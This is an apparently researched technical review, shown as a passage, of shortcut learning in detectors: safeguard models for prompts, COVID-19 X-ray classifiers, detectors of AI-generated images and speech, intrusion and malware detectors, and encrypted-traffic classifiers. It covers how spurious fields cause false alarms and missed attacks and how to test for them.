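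Tasawong and colleagues attribute this pattern to keywords, but keywords can explain only part of it. WildGuardTest has almost the same mix of words as OR-Bench, yet precision was more than twice as high on WildGuardTest. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains. All six safeguard models in the study had a precision below 75% on OR-Bench, so its harmless prompts are probably difficult for any filter.

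For a more direct test, the researchers estimated how a prompt would score on its words alone. They shuffled the words, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, ran WildGuard on the result, and subtracted part of that score from the original:

adjusted score = score of the prompt − α × λ × score of the shuffled prompt

Here λ is a weight that grows with the share of associated words in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. At full strength, correcting for words associated with harmful prompts raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words associated with safe prompts raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%.

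The vocabulary therefore led to correct classifications as well as wrong ones. A stricter or looser threshold would have similarly traded one kind of error for another, so these figures are weaker evidence of a shortcut than the meaningless strings are. The best F1 score after correction was 80.8, up from 79.6, a small gain for a method that has to run the model twice.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

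For a COVID-19 detector, the content is the lung tissue in the X-ray. In the first year of the pandemic, many developers took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. Anything that differed between the collections could predict the diagnosis, including the text printed on the image, the patient's position and the machine's settings.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee recreated such detectors in 2021. The models did very well on held-back X-rays from the original collections, but their accuracy fell by half on X-rays from other hospitals, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked. They then trained models on data in which both classes came from a single region, expecting fewer irrelevant differences between the classes, and saw a similar fall.

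The researchers used several methods, including attribution maps, to find out what the models had learned. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but text markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm in others. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team also swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the models' performance depended on them. The swap is better evidence than the maps because it changed the markers without changing the lungs.

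In another experiment, generative networks altered negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The detectors usually misclassified the altered images, which shows that they used something the networks had changed. But those changes could have included real signs of disease as well as markers.

DeGrave also pointed out that a model might infer a patient's age from an X-ray and use it because COVID-19 was more common among older patients. That link could well hold at other hospitals, at least for a time, so age is closer to supporting evidence than a text marker is. He objected that doctors would not expect the result to reflect age and could be misled. He thought the models were rarely or never used clinically, but at least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

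### A control for harder cases

Accuracy could also have fallen because COVID-19 was harder to see in the outside X-rays. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) provide a comparison that addresses this possibility in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They trained one model on COVIDx, a public collection assembled from several sources, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where both classes came from the same hospitals in the same months. They tested both models on the same three outside collections.

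| Training data | Own test data | University of Wisconsin | 11 hospitals in Spain | MIDRC, a US collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

These are AUROC values, so the COVIDx model did only slightly better than guessing on cases from the new hospitals. The Henry Ford model did as well on outside cases as on its own, so the outside cases were not too hard. The COVIDx model had the higher ordinary test score, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the wrong model.

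Zhang and colleagues suspected that image contrast and sharpness, which vary with the machine and its software, were acting as shortcuts. They took 46,894 X-rays without any findings, split them at random, and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. Because none of the X-rays had findings, a network trained to tell the halves apart could learn nothing about disease. They then applied these networks to the COVID-19 collections. On COVIDx, the sharpness network separated positive from negative patients with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast network with 0.81. On the three outside collections, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

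This is a content-blind baseline for a signal that nobody can delete as a separate field. It shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the COVIDx model used it, because the researchers did not retrain the model on images with corrected contrast and sharpness. They also prepared the COVIDx images differently from all the others, so some of the model's drop in performance may be due to ordinary domain shift.

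More recent results are better. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six studies from 2022 to 2025, includes a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza and healthy lungs on CT scans. The model's AUROC was 0.91 on internal data and 0.90 on external data. A detector of multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans scored 0.95 internally and 0.933 externally when its training data included synthetic images, but only 0.836 externally without them. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, five current X-ray models lost between 0.9 and 2.7 points on outside data.

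Six studies are too few to establish a trend, and a small drop in performance on data from another source does not prove that a model relies on the right tissue. If every hospital marks its sickest patients' X-rays in the same way, a model could rely on the marks at all of them, so developers still look for shortcuts before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free tools for finding them and lists patient positioning and text annotations among the signals that can mislead a model.

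### Generated images and the JPEG format

A detector of AI-generated images is meant to find traces that the generator left in the pixels. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, showed that detectors were also using the image's compression and size. They studied GenImage, a large benchmark that pairs photographs with the output of eight generators. The photographs came from an older collection of JPEG files, which discard some detail, but the generated images were PNG files, which keep every pixel intact. The photographs also varied in size, while each generator's images were all one size.

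Researchers ran a source-disjoint test on GenImage by training detectors on one generator's images and testing them on the others. The test could not expose the compression shortcut because real and generated images differed in file format in the same way for all eight generators. The held-out source has to differ in the process that created the shortcut, so switching to a new generator with the same file format is not enough.

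Grommelt and colleagues therefore varied the compression. They trained a standard image network on each generator's subset and compressed the test images to different JPEG qualities, where a lower number means more compression. They then trained new versions on photographs and generated images that were all at quality 96. The last column of the table shows a separate test, on uncompressed photographs, of a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney.

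| JPEG quality of test images | Accuracy, original training | Accuracy, equal compression in training | Photographs correctly classified as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | – | – | 80.5% |
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% | 94.8% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% | 99.95% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% | 100% |

Even light compression reduced the original detectors' accuracy almost to chance. Nearly all the errors were generated images classified as real. The loss of the generator's traces can't be the only cause, because compression also made photographs more likely to be classified as real, and photographs contain no such traces. The shortcut therefore led to missed fakes among generated images saved as JPEGs and false alarms on about a fifth of the uncompressed photographs.

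Training on equally compressed images helped, but accuracy still fell as compression increased, so some of the loss probably comes from damaged traces. Detectors trained this way also did slightly better on unfamiliar generators. Grommelt and colleagues had expected them to do slightly worse, since the old shortcut worked for all of the generators.

Detectors also used size as a shortcut, making more mistakes on photographs whose size was close to that of the generated images in their training data. The researchers then matched size, compression and subject matter for three generators that produce images of 512 by 512 pixels. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for the standard network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a newer design, although the matched training sets had less than a quarter as many images.

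In one test, detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on images from Wukong, a generator with the same image size. This drop was expected, because part of their earlier success on Wukong had come from that shared size.

The real and generated images in GenImage still differ in other ways. For example, Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection of photographs from the one used for the benchmark's real images, and some generators add a hidden watermark. Later researchers have built test sets with fewer such differences. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a corrected sample of GenImage with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images at similar compression, another set of uncompressed real and generated images, and images from social networks. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports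 results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs, so readers can see whether a detector's score depends on the format.

### Synthetic speech and the silence before it

In the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, long the standard benchmark for synthetic speech detectors, the silence around the voice predicted whether a clip was genuine or generated, although detectors are supposed to classify clips by the voice itself. Developers of speech generators usually trim silence from their training recordings, so speech starts almost immediately in the generated clips, while the genuine recordings still had their pauses.

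Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a small network to detect fake speech using only the length of the silence at the start of each clip. Its equal error rate was 15.1%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged equals the share of fake clips missed, and guessing gives 50%. The network did worse on the development data, at 31.1%, because fewer generators in that data leave out the silence.

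A synthetic-speech detector had an error rate of 7.35% on the original test clips. When Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from those clips without retraining the detector, the rate rose to 35.32%. They still consider some use of silence legitimate. The silence in a real recording contains faint noise from the room and microphone, which a generator may not imitate perfectly, so that noise can be supporting evidence. The length of the silence, however, is an artefact of how people prepared the clips.

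Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, repeated the test with WavLM, a newer speech model, and added data from another source. They trained small classifiers on ASVspoof 2019 using the outputs of each of WavLM's 12 layers, with and without the silence at the start and end of the clips. The outside data came from In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. These are the equal error rates for one of the better layers.

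| Training clips | Test clips | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Original | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

A classifier trained on the original clips used the silence, since trimming it from the test clips multiplied the classifier's errors by five. Across all 12 layers, trimming raised the error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, with the smallest increase at the layer shown in the table. But the silence explains only part of the failure on outside data. In In-the-Wild the pattern is reversed, with a median of 0.24 seconds of silence before fake speech and none before genuine speech. A detector that used only silence would have done no better than guessing there, but this one was right about 82% of the time. Training and testing without silence lowered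 its error rate on In-the-Wild by only about three points.

The trimming experiment shows that silence explains only part of the difference between 1.5% and 18%. The remaining gap, from 6% to 15%, must have other causes, such as background noise, unfamiliar generators or undiscovered shortcuts. Trimming improved results on In-the-Wild by 2.0 to 4.4 points across the six main versions of the classifier, but the benefit was statistically clear in only three once Elabid and Arar allowed for the small number of speakers.

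An experiment by Rubio and colleagues shows which kind of error a shortcut causes, which an equal error rate does not. They added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of clips and calculated an error score for a detector at a fixed threshold. The score rose at least 44-fold in all four versions, and it was almost the same whether they padded every clip or only the fake ones. Most of the new errors were therefore fakes that the detector accepted. Padding at the start may exaggerate the effect, because the detector used only about four seconds of audio and the padding could have pushed out most of the speech. Padding at the end would not do that to a short clip.

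The newer ASVspoof 5 dataset only partly corrects the problem. Its creators trimmed the silence from the evaluation clips but left the difference in silence between genuine and fake speech in the training clips. When Rubio and colleagues combined those training clips with the 2019 training data, silence separated genuine from fake speech even more strongly than before. A detector trained on the combined data can still learn the shortcut, although relying on it will now lower the detector's score on the official test.

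In FakeAVCeleb, a collection of manipulated videos, detectors can use silence at the start of a clip as a shortcut. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) therefore compares only detectors that are robust to it. All of them did well on videos with altered lip movements but much worse on videos that combined swapped faces with the original sound, a weakness that the older test procedure had hidden.

*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a detector that can show when it is relying on such a shortcut. It combines several small models, each trained to find one type of flaw, plus one that measures only the pattern of silences. On speech from some generators in ASVspoof 2019, the silence model contributed very strong evidence of a fake where the others had found little. An operator who saw that a verdict depended on silence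 alone would know to distrust it.

Attempts to make detectors more robust can introduce a new shortcut. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) examines codecs, the programs that compress speech for storage or transmission. Heavy compression raised one detector's error rate on the In-the-Wild dataset from 8.3% to 25.1%. The researchers then trained detectors on speech that a neural codec, one based on a neural network, had compressed and rebuilt. With one such codec, the average error rate on speech from seven neural codecs fell from 23.5% to 19.2%, but the rate under heavy ordinary compression rose to 27.0%. The researchers found that this training led detectors to associate traces of compression with fake speech, which would make them more likely to flag compressed recordings of real speech.

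## How a shortcut becomes a false alarm or a missed attack

When the auxiliary field and the content point to different answers, a detector that relies on a shortcut follows the field. This causes both false alarms and missed attacks.

| Content | Auxiliary field | Detector's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | present | malicious | attack detected |
| harmful | absent | harmless | missed attack |
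| harmless | present | malicious | false alarm |
| harmless | absent | harmless | correct |

All the errors are in the two middle rows, so the number of errors depends on how often those combinations occur. That frequency can change while the detector stays the same.

Most detectors use both the field and the content. Suppose the content gives a request a score s, which is positive if the domain name looks generated and negative if it looks ordinary. The detector adds an amount w if the field is present, subtracts w if it is absent, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. A request with the field therefore raises an alarm when s > −w, while one without it does so only when s > w. As a result, the detector raises false alarms on harmless requests that score between −w and 0 if they carry the field, and misses attacks that score between 0 and w if they lack it.

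The field also corrects some errors, such as missed attacks that have ordinary-looking names but carry the field. As long as the correlation holds, these corrections can outnumber the new errors, so training can favor a large w.

### A million requests

Suppose a company's proxy logs 1,000,000 requests in a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A short user agent appears in 95% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless requests, and a detector flags every request that has one. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, its accuracy, precision and recall are all 95%.

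Later, the company installs a monitoring tool that sends a short user agent, which raises the share of harmless requests with a short user agent from 5% to 10%. The attackers also update their software to copy a browser's user agent, and now only 40% of attacks have a short one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 950 | 400 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 600 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 99,900 |
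| Precision | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy on live traffic | 95% | 90% |

Missed attacks rise twelvefold, but accuracy falls by only five points because nearly all the traffic is harmless.

The same result follows from the odds that a request is an attack:

odds with the field = odds before seeing the field × (share of attacks with it / share of harmless requests with it)

At first, the user agent field multiplies the odds of an attack by 95/5 = 19, from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 53. After the changes, it multiplies them by only 40/10 = 4. The field is still evidence of an attack, but far too weak to justify an alarm by itself.

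Whether false alarms or missed attacks are more common depends on how the detector combines the shortcut field, such as the user agent, with the content. Suppose a content rule flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests, and these rates are the same for every user agent.

| Alarm rule | Before: attacks detected / false alarms | After: attacks detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Short user agent | 950 / 49,950 | 400 / 99,900 |
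| Suspicious content | 900 / 9,990 | 900 / 9,990 |
| Either one | 995 / about 59,400 | 940 / about 108,900 |
| Both together | 855 / about 500 | 360 / about 1,000 |

The rule that requires both conditions looks by far the best at first, with a precision of 63%. Its failure would also be the easiest to overlook, because after the changes it misses 640 attacks while its false alarms rise by only about 500 a day. Jacobs and colleagues' forest may have missed the new Heartbleed attacks in a similar way.

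### When attacks are rare

The detector in the example raised 49,950 false alarms even before anything changed, because harmless requests outnumbered attacks by 999 to 1. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated the consequences for network security.

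His example is a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. One record in 50,000 therefore belongs to an intrusion. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are true:

P(intrusion | alarm) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are true. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions but still wrongly flags just 1 harmless record in 100,000, 58% of its alarms are true. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognise intrusions.

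This makes a shortcut especially damaging when it also occurs in harmless traffic. In the million-request example, each additional 0.1% of harmless requests with a short user agent adds 999 false alarms, which is more than the number of attacks the detector finds. For half the detector's alarms to be true, fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests could have a short user agent. One newly installed program that sends short user agents could easily push the share above that limit.

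A detector with good test scores can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Classifiers for Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest wrongly flagged 20 of 17,805 harmless records, or 0.11%. Its reported accuracy of 99.1% implies that it missed about 300 attacks, for a recall of roughly 98%. About half of the test records were attacks. If only 1 in 1,000 requests were an attack, the same error rates would make slightly more than half the alarms false. *BARS* (2026) gives an example in which a 1% false-positive rate on 10 million harmless connections a day produces about 100,000 false alerts, far more than a typical security team can examine.

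False alarms can also cause missed attacks, because analysts have limited time. If the company's analysts could check 500 randomly chosen alarms a day, they would find about nine of the 1,000 attacks before the changes and two afterwards. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw so many false alarms would start ignoring every alarm. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false.

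### Why live traffic differs from the test

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) is a widely cited account of why learned intrusion detection does much better in research than in practice. Arp and colleagues draw on it for several warnings, including that real traffic is so diverse that a threshold chosen on test data may produce a very different error rate on a live network. A shortcut makes this worse, because the error rate then also depends on which programs the company's staff use.

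Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between what a detector measures and what an operator needs to know. An alarm caused by a short user agent shows that a request is unusual, but not whether or why it is harmful. The analyst has to investigate, so each false alarm takes time. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists this gap, the heavy burden of false alarms and constantly changing background traffic as obstacles to evaluating such systems.

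### Why a random test split hides the failure

A random split gives the test data the same mix of field values and content as the training data. In a balanced test set of 2,000 requests from the example, the user agent and the label agree on 1,900 and disagree on 100. The user-agent detector gets the 1,900 right and the 100 wrong, scoring 95%. The content rule scores 94.5%, so a team choosing by overall score would pick the detector that ignores the content. On the 100 disagreements, the content rule gets about 95 right and the user-agent detector gets none right.

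The remedy is to test attacks without the field and harmless requests with it, and to report the results for each group separately. About 100 examples per group would give each error rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Finding 100 attacks without the field by random sampling takes about 2,000 attacks if 5% lack it, and about 100,000 if only 0.1% do. Researchers will therefore often have to search for such cases or construct them, as Kisielewicz and colleagues did with benign twins. They still need a test with a realistic mix of traffic, because they can't estimate live precision from the proportions in a constructed set.

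In some recordings, the shortcut and the correct label almost never disagree. Arp and colleagues noticed that in the Mirai recording used to test Kitsune, all harmless activity seems to stop when the attack begins, after 74 minutes. They compared Kitsune with a simple rule that used only packet counts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. However this recording is split, it can't test how a detector handles a busy but harmless network, or an attack that sends few packets.

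If attackers change their software partway through a longer recording, a random split puts both versions in the training data, so the test measures how well the detector handles a change it has already seen. Arp and colleagues call this temporal snooping. Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic avoids it, but covers only the changes that occurred during the recording.

Axelsson noticed a similar weakness in a DARPA comparison of intrusion detectors. Detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false alarm rates did not rise correspondingly. He suspected that the organisers had varied the attacks between training and test but not the harmless background traffic, which would favour detectors that define normal behaviour too narrowly. He could not check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data. Mahoney and Chan later found that simulated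 traffic varied far less than real traffic, which makes his suspicion more plausible.

### Both errors in one experiment

Arp and colleagues measured how an app's source can mislead Android malware detectors. Researchers often take their apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from several stores. In a random sample, most harmless apps come from Google Play, while malicious ones come mainly from Chinese stores. A detector can therefore get much of its score by recognising the store.

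The researchers built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. They trained linear classifiers on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs. The error counts below follow from the reported precision and recall.

| | Drebin, malware from Chinese stores | Drebin, malware from Google Play | Opseqs, malware from Chinese stores | Opseqs, malware from Google Play |
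|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed per 1,000 malicious apps | 36 | 154 | 117 | 266 |
| False alarms per 10,000 harmless apps | about 30 | about 60 | about 190 | about 300 |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |

When all apps came from the same store, Drebin's features produced four times as many misses and twice as many false alarms, yet accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so malware that contains it is more likely to get through, and harmless apps without it are more likely to raise an alarm. These errors are the reverse of those in the user-agent example.

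The researchers trained a new classifier for each dataset, so the experiment does not measure how a detector trained on the mixed stores would perform on Google Play. Such a detector would probably do worse than the retrained one, which could learn that the store was uninformative. Malware on Google Play had already passed the store's own checks, so it may be harder to recognise, which could also explain some of the difference.

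### How common the problem is in published research

The 30 papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed had appeared at four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. All used machine learning prominently, on subjects including malware, network intrusion and software vulnerabilities. Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. The reviewers counted a problem only if it was clear from the paper or its code and data, and only if the paper had neither corrected the bias nor limited its claims accordingly.

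The reviewers found spurious correlations in only six papers (20%), too few to give a precise share for the field. Sampling bias, a common cause of spurious correlations, means that the data do not represent the real problem. The reviewers found it at least partly present in 90% of the papers.

Even with the code and data, it can be difficult to tell what a model has learned. Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. In its dataset, some memory buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code, as did 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32. But VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders before the code reaches the network, so the network could not have read the size directly. A simple linear model that counted sequences of three code elements gives better evidence of what the network learned. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the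 linear model missed 3.7% of the vulnerabilities, while VulDeePecker missed 18.2%. The network had apparently learned little about the structure of the code beyond which elements occurred together.

*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) restates the researchers' earlier findings with counts from the same 30 papers, so it is not a second measurement. It also reports a survey of those papers' authors. Of the 135 contacted, 49 replied, representing 13 papers. They agreed with 63% of the reviewers' findings on average, and all accepted that their paper might have at least one of the ten problems in the review.

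A newer review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026), covered 72 papers on language models and security published in 2023 and 2024. It found spurious correlations fully present in four papers, partly present in one and likely present in 17, or 31% in total. Only two of these 22 papers discussed the problem. The 31% does not show that shortcuts have become more common since the earlier review, because "likely" means that the reviewers considered the problem probable but had no explicit evidence. Counting only the papers where it was fully present gives 5.6%.

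Evertz and colleagues also cite research in which language models could not distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired versions of the same functions. Such pairs test whether a model detects the flaw itself, since the repair removes the flaw but keeps most of the function's other features. A model that relies on those other features will flag both versions or neither.

### Few reports from the field

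These reviews count flaws in research papers, not errors in working detectors. Few published reports appear to trace a live detector's false alarms or missed attacks to a specific auxiliary field. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* lists dataset audits, surveys and theory in its review of earlier work, but no such reports. Machlica and colleagues examined false alarms from live traffic, but attributed them to how the web addresses looked.

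*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) comes closer to naming a cause. Its detector raised two false alarms on 12,077 harmless events in replayed botnet traffic. The developers traced both to a network adapter created by virtual-machine software and expect them to disappear on ordinary hardware, though they have not tested this. However, the test was a laboratory replay, and tracing an alarm to its traffic does not show which field the detector used.

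Companies probably have little reason to publish the false alarms and missed attacks that shortcuts cause, and their logs contain private data. But an operator could check whether the user agent is responsible without much extra work, by changing it in each confirmed false alarm and seeing whether the alarm disappears. The same test works for a missed attack, but only after someone has discovered the attack by other means.

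## Removing the field: as a test and as a remedy

If developers suspect that a detector relies too heavily on one field, they can delete the field and retrain the detector. This tests how well the detector can do without the field. It also serves as a remedy, because the new detector cannot use the deleted field. But another field may supply the same signal, and the deletion also discards any supporting evidence the field contained.

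### Four sets of fields

In September 2026, Uday Shankar Roy and Mahbuba Jahan Minu applied this test to attacks on internet-connected devices in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*. Their dataset, CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, has 3,617,388 records, each summarising one connection. About 849,000 are harmless background traffic, and the rest come from 126 recording sessions, which include seven types of attack.

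Roy and Minu audited the data and found two obvious shortcuts. In six of the seven attack types, a single machine sent 99.50% of the attack records. The exception is ARP spoofing, in which an attacker on a local network redirects other devices' traffic through its own machine. The dataset's creators also recorded the background traffic first and then each attack type in its own period, so the date alone reveals a lot about the label.

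The content here is the connection's behaviour, which 55 fields describe through byte counts, durations, packet sizes and the gaps between packets. The auxiliary fields are six machine identifiers, two port numbers, 12 values about the application and protocol, and six timestamps. Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on different sets of these fields. For each attack type, they randomly split the sessions three times, using 80% for training and the rest for testing.

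The table gives the average macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless records. LightGBM builds small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Fields | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except timestamps | 88.36% | 89.11% | 88.66% | 89.86% |
| The same without machine identifiers | 88.07% | 89.09% | 88.65% | 89.33% |
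| Behaviour only | 92.58% | 92.59% | 92.55% | 90.62% |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.28% | 97.37% | 84.07% | 90.62% |

Deleting the machine identifiers changed almost nothing, even though one machine sent nearly all the attacks. The first set of models may still have relied on the identifiers, because models retrained without them could have used the remaining fields instead. Testing this would require scrambling the identifiers in the test data without retraining the first models.

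LightGBM's score rose from 88.07% to 92.58% when Roy and Minu also dropped the ports and the application and protocol fields. They conclude that these fields had tied the models to the test network. The 4.5-point gain is smaller than the standard deviations across the three divisions, which were 6.5 and 8.2 points. Three models had the same standard deviation of 8.18 points on behaviour alone, so most of the variation probably came from which sessions were in the test set. If so, the gain might still be consistent within each division, but the paper reports only averages and standard deviations.

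### Why separate sessions did not block the timestamp shortcut

Putting training and test records in separate sessions stops a model from benefiting by recognising a session it saw in training. In these data, though, all sessions with the same type of attack came from the same period, so their timestamps were close even across the split. A tree could learn to flag nearly everything between two dates. That rule would usually be right for ARP spoofing, since 86% of the records in the spoofing sessions are attacks. Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's recall on spoofing from 35.66% to 99.50%. Most other attack sessions contain more harmless traffic, so the trees had to combine the date with the connection's behaviour.

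The linear model gained nothing from the timestamps. It gives each timestamp one weight, so its score can only rise or fall steadily with time and cannot single out a period in the middle. The neural network did worse with them, mainly because its recall on denial-of-service floods fell from 99.89% to an average of 72.52%. The standard deviation was 47.57 points, which fits two runs near 100% and one near 18%, so a single bad run probably explains most of the drop.

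Roy and Minu also tested LightGBM with a random split. Without machine identifiers or timestamps, recall on attacks rose from 79.65% to 93.65%, which suggests that the random split overstated how well the model would perform on new sessions. With behaviour and timestamps, recall was above 99% under both splits, so comparing them would not have revealed the model's reliance on timestamps, the most obvious shortcut.

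Splitting these data by date would not help either, because holding out a period would remove a whole type of attack from training. A proper test needs recordings of each attack in several periods, along with harmless traffic from the same periods.

### An attack that the behaviour fields could not show

In DNS beaconing, an infected device regularly contacts its controller through what look like ordinary domain lookups. The dataset has 1,611 records of it, among more than a million harmless ones. The three nonlinear models caught 27.78% of the beaconing records when given all fields except timestamps, but no model caught any when given behaviour alone.

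Roy and Minu attribute the earlier detections to the attacker's address, which the models had memorised. That is plausible, but the behaviour set also lacks the ports and the application and protocol fields. The paper doesn't give the recall for the set that lacks only the machine identifiers, so readers cannot tell which deletion mattered. If the address was responsible, the 27.78% did not reflect real skill, but if an unusual application value was responsible, the deletion may have removed supporting evidence.

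Better use of the same fields might not solve the problem, because a single beacon looks like any other lookup. Beacons are distinguishable by their repetition, which a detector can detect only by examining many connections together. Roy and Minu suggest this but did not test it.

### Encrypted packets that reveal their own connection

A related group of classifiers tries to identify which website or application produced encrypted traffic. Several first train on large amounts of unlabelled traffic, as language models do on text, and then on labelled packets. Their developers reported accuracies of up to 98%, and some argued that the models had found patterns in the encrypted data. Two 2025 re-examinations found that much of this accuracy came from header fields.

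Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested six pre-trained models, including their own Pcap-Encoder, on packets from visits to 120 websites. Earlier studies had split such packets at random, so packets from one connection could be in both the training and the test data. The researchers repeated the random split, then used a second split that kept all packets from a connection in either the training or the test data.

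| Model | Packets split at random | Connections kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% |

With the random split, a model can score well by recognising connections. Computers number the bytes they send and acknowledge, starting each connection from random values, so packets from the same connection have nearby sequence and acknowledgement numbers. Their TCP timestamps, a separate header option, are also close together. A model that has seen one packet from a visit to a website can use these numbers to match later packets to that visit, but they don't help it classify packets from other visits.

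Some of the drop may have come from having fewer training examples. When Zhao, Dettori and colleagues kept connections apart, they also discarded training packets until every website had an equal number. In a related test that classified whole connections, ET-BERT's score rose when they went back to the original, unbalanced split.

Their experiment with ET-BERT on randomly split packets better isolates the effect of the fields. They replaced the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps with random values, first in only the test data and then in both the training and test data.

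| Fields randomised in | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 97.4% |
| Test data only | 19.5% |
| Training and test data | 52.2% |

The fall to 19.5% measures how much the existing model relied on these fields, and the 52.2% shows how much a model retrained without them could learn. Retraining recovered less than half of the loss here, but it restored almost all the accuracy in Cherepanov and colleagues' VPN experiment. The 52.2% probably still includes some leakage, because other header fields can also identify a connection.

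A model that loses one identifier can rely on another. A simple random forest reached 98.9% accuracy on randomly split packets when its inputs included IP addresses, and parts of the addresses ranked highly among those inputs. After the researchers deleted the addresses, sequence and acknowledgement numbers moved up the ranking, and the forest was still 92.6% accurate.

Pcap-Encoder's lead also needs qualifying because it receives internet addresses, which the developers of the other pre-trained models had removed or disguised. In a version whose pre-trained part stayed fixed, removing the addresses lowered its macro-F1 on the websites from 63.7% to 13.0%. TrafficFormer scored 24.0% under the same conditions. Deleting the encrypted data, by contrast, lowered Pcap-Encoder's score by only 0.1 points.

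### Which header fields mattered

Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran 348 experiments in *SoK* to measure how particular fields affect ET-BERT and YaTC. They used ten websites from each of two datasets, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They trained a new model for every experiment and averaged the results over different ways of dividing the traffic into examples.

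With all fields intact, ET-BERT averaged 96% and YaTC 90%. Randomising hardware addresses, internet addresses and ports lowered the averages to 51% and 62%. The effect varied by dataset. By the published figures, ET-BERT fell to about 33% on one and 70% on the other.

They then left those fields randomised and tested further groups, using only the designs in which one connection can supply several examples.

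| Also randomised | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 63% | 60% |
| Packet identifiers, checksums, sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 57% | 55% |
| Window size and TCP options, including timestamps | 57% | 56% |
| Both groups and the server name | 49% | 49% |

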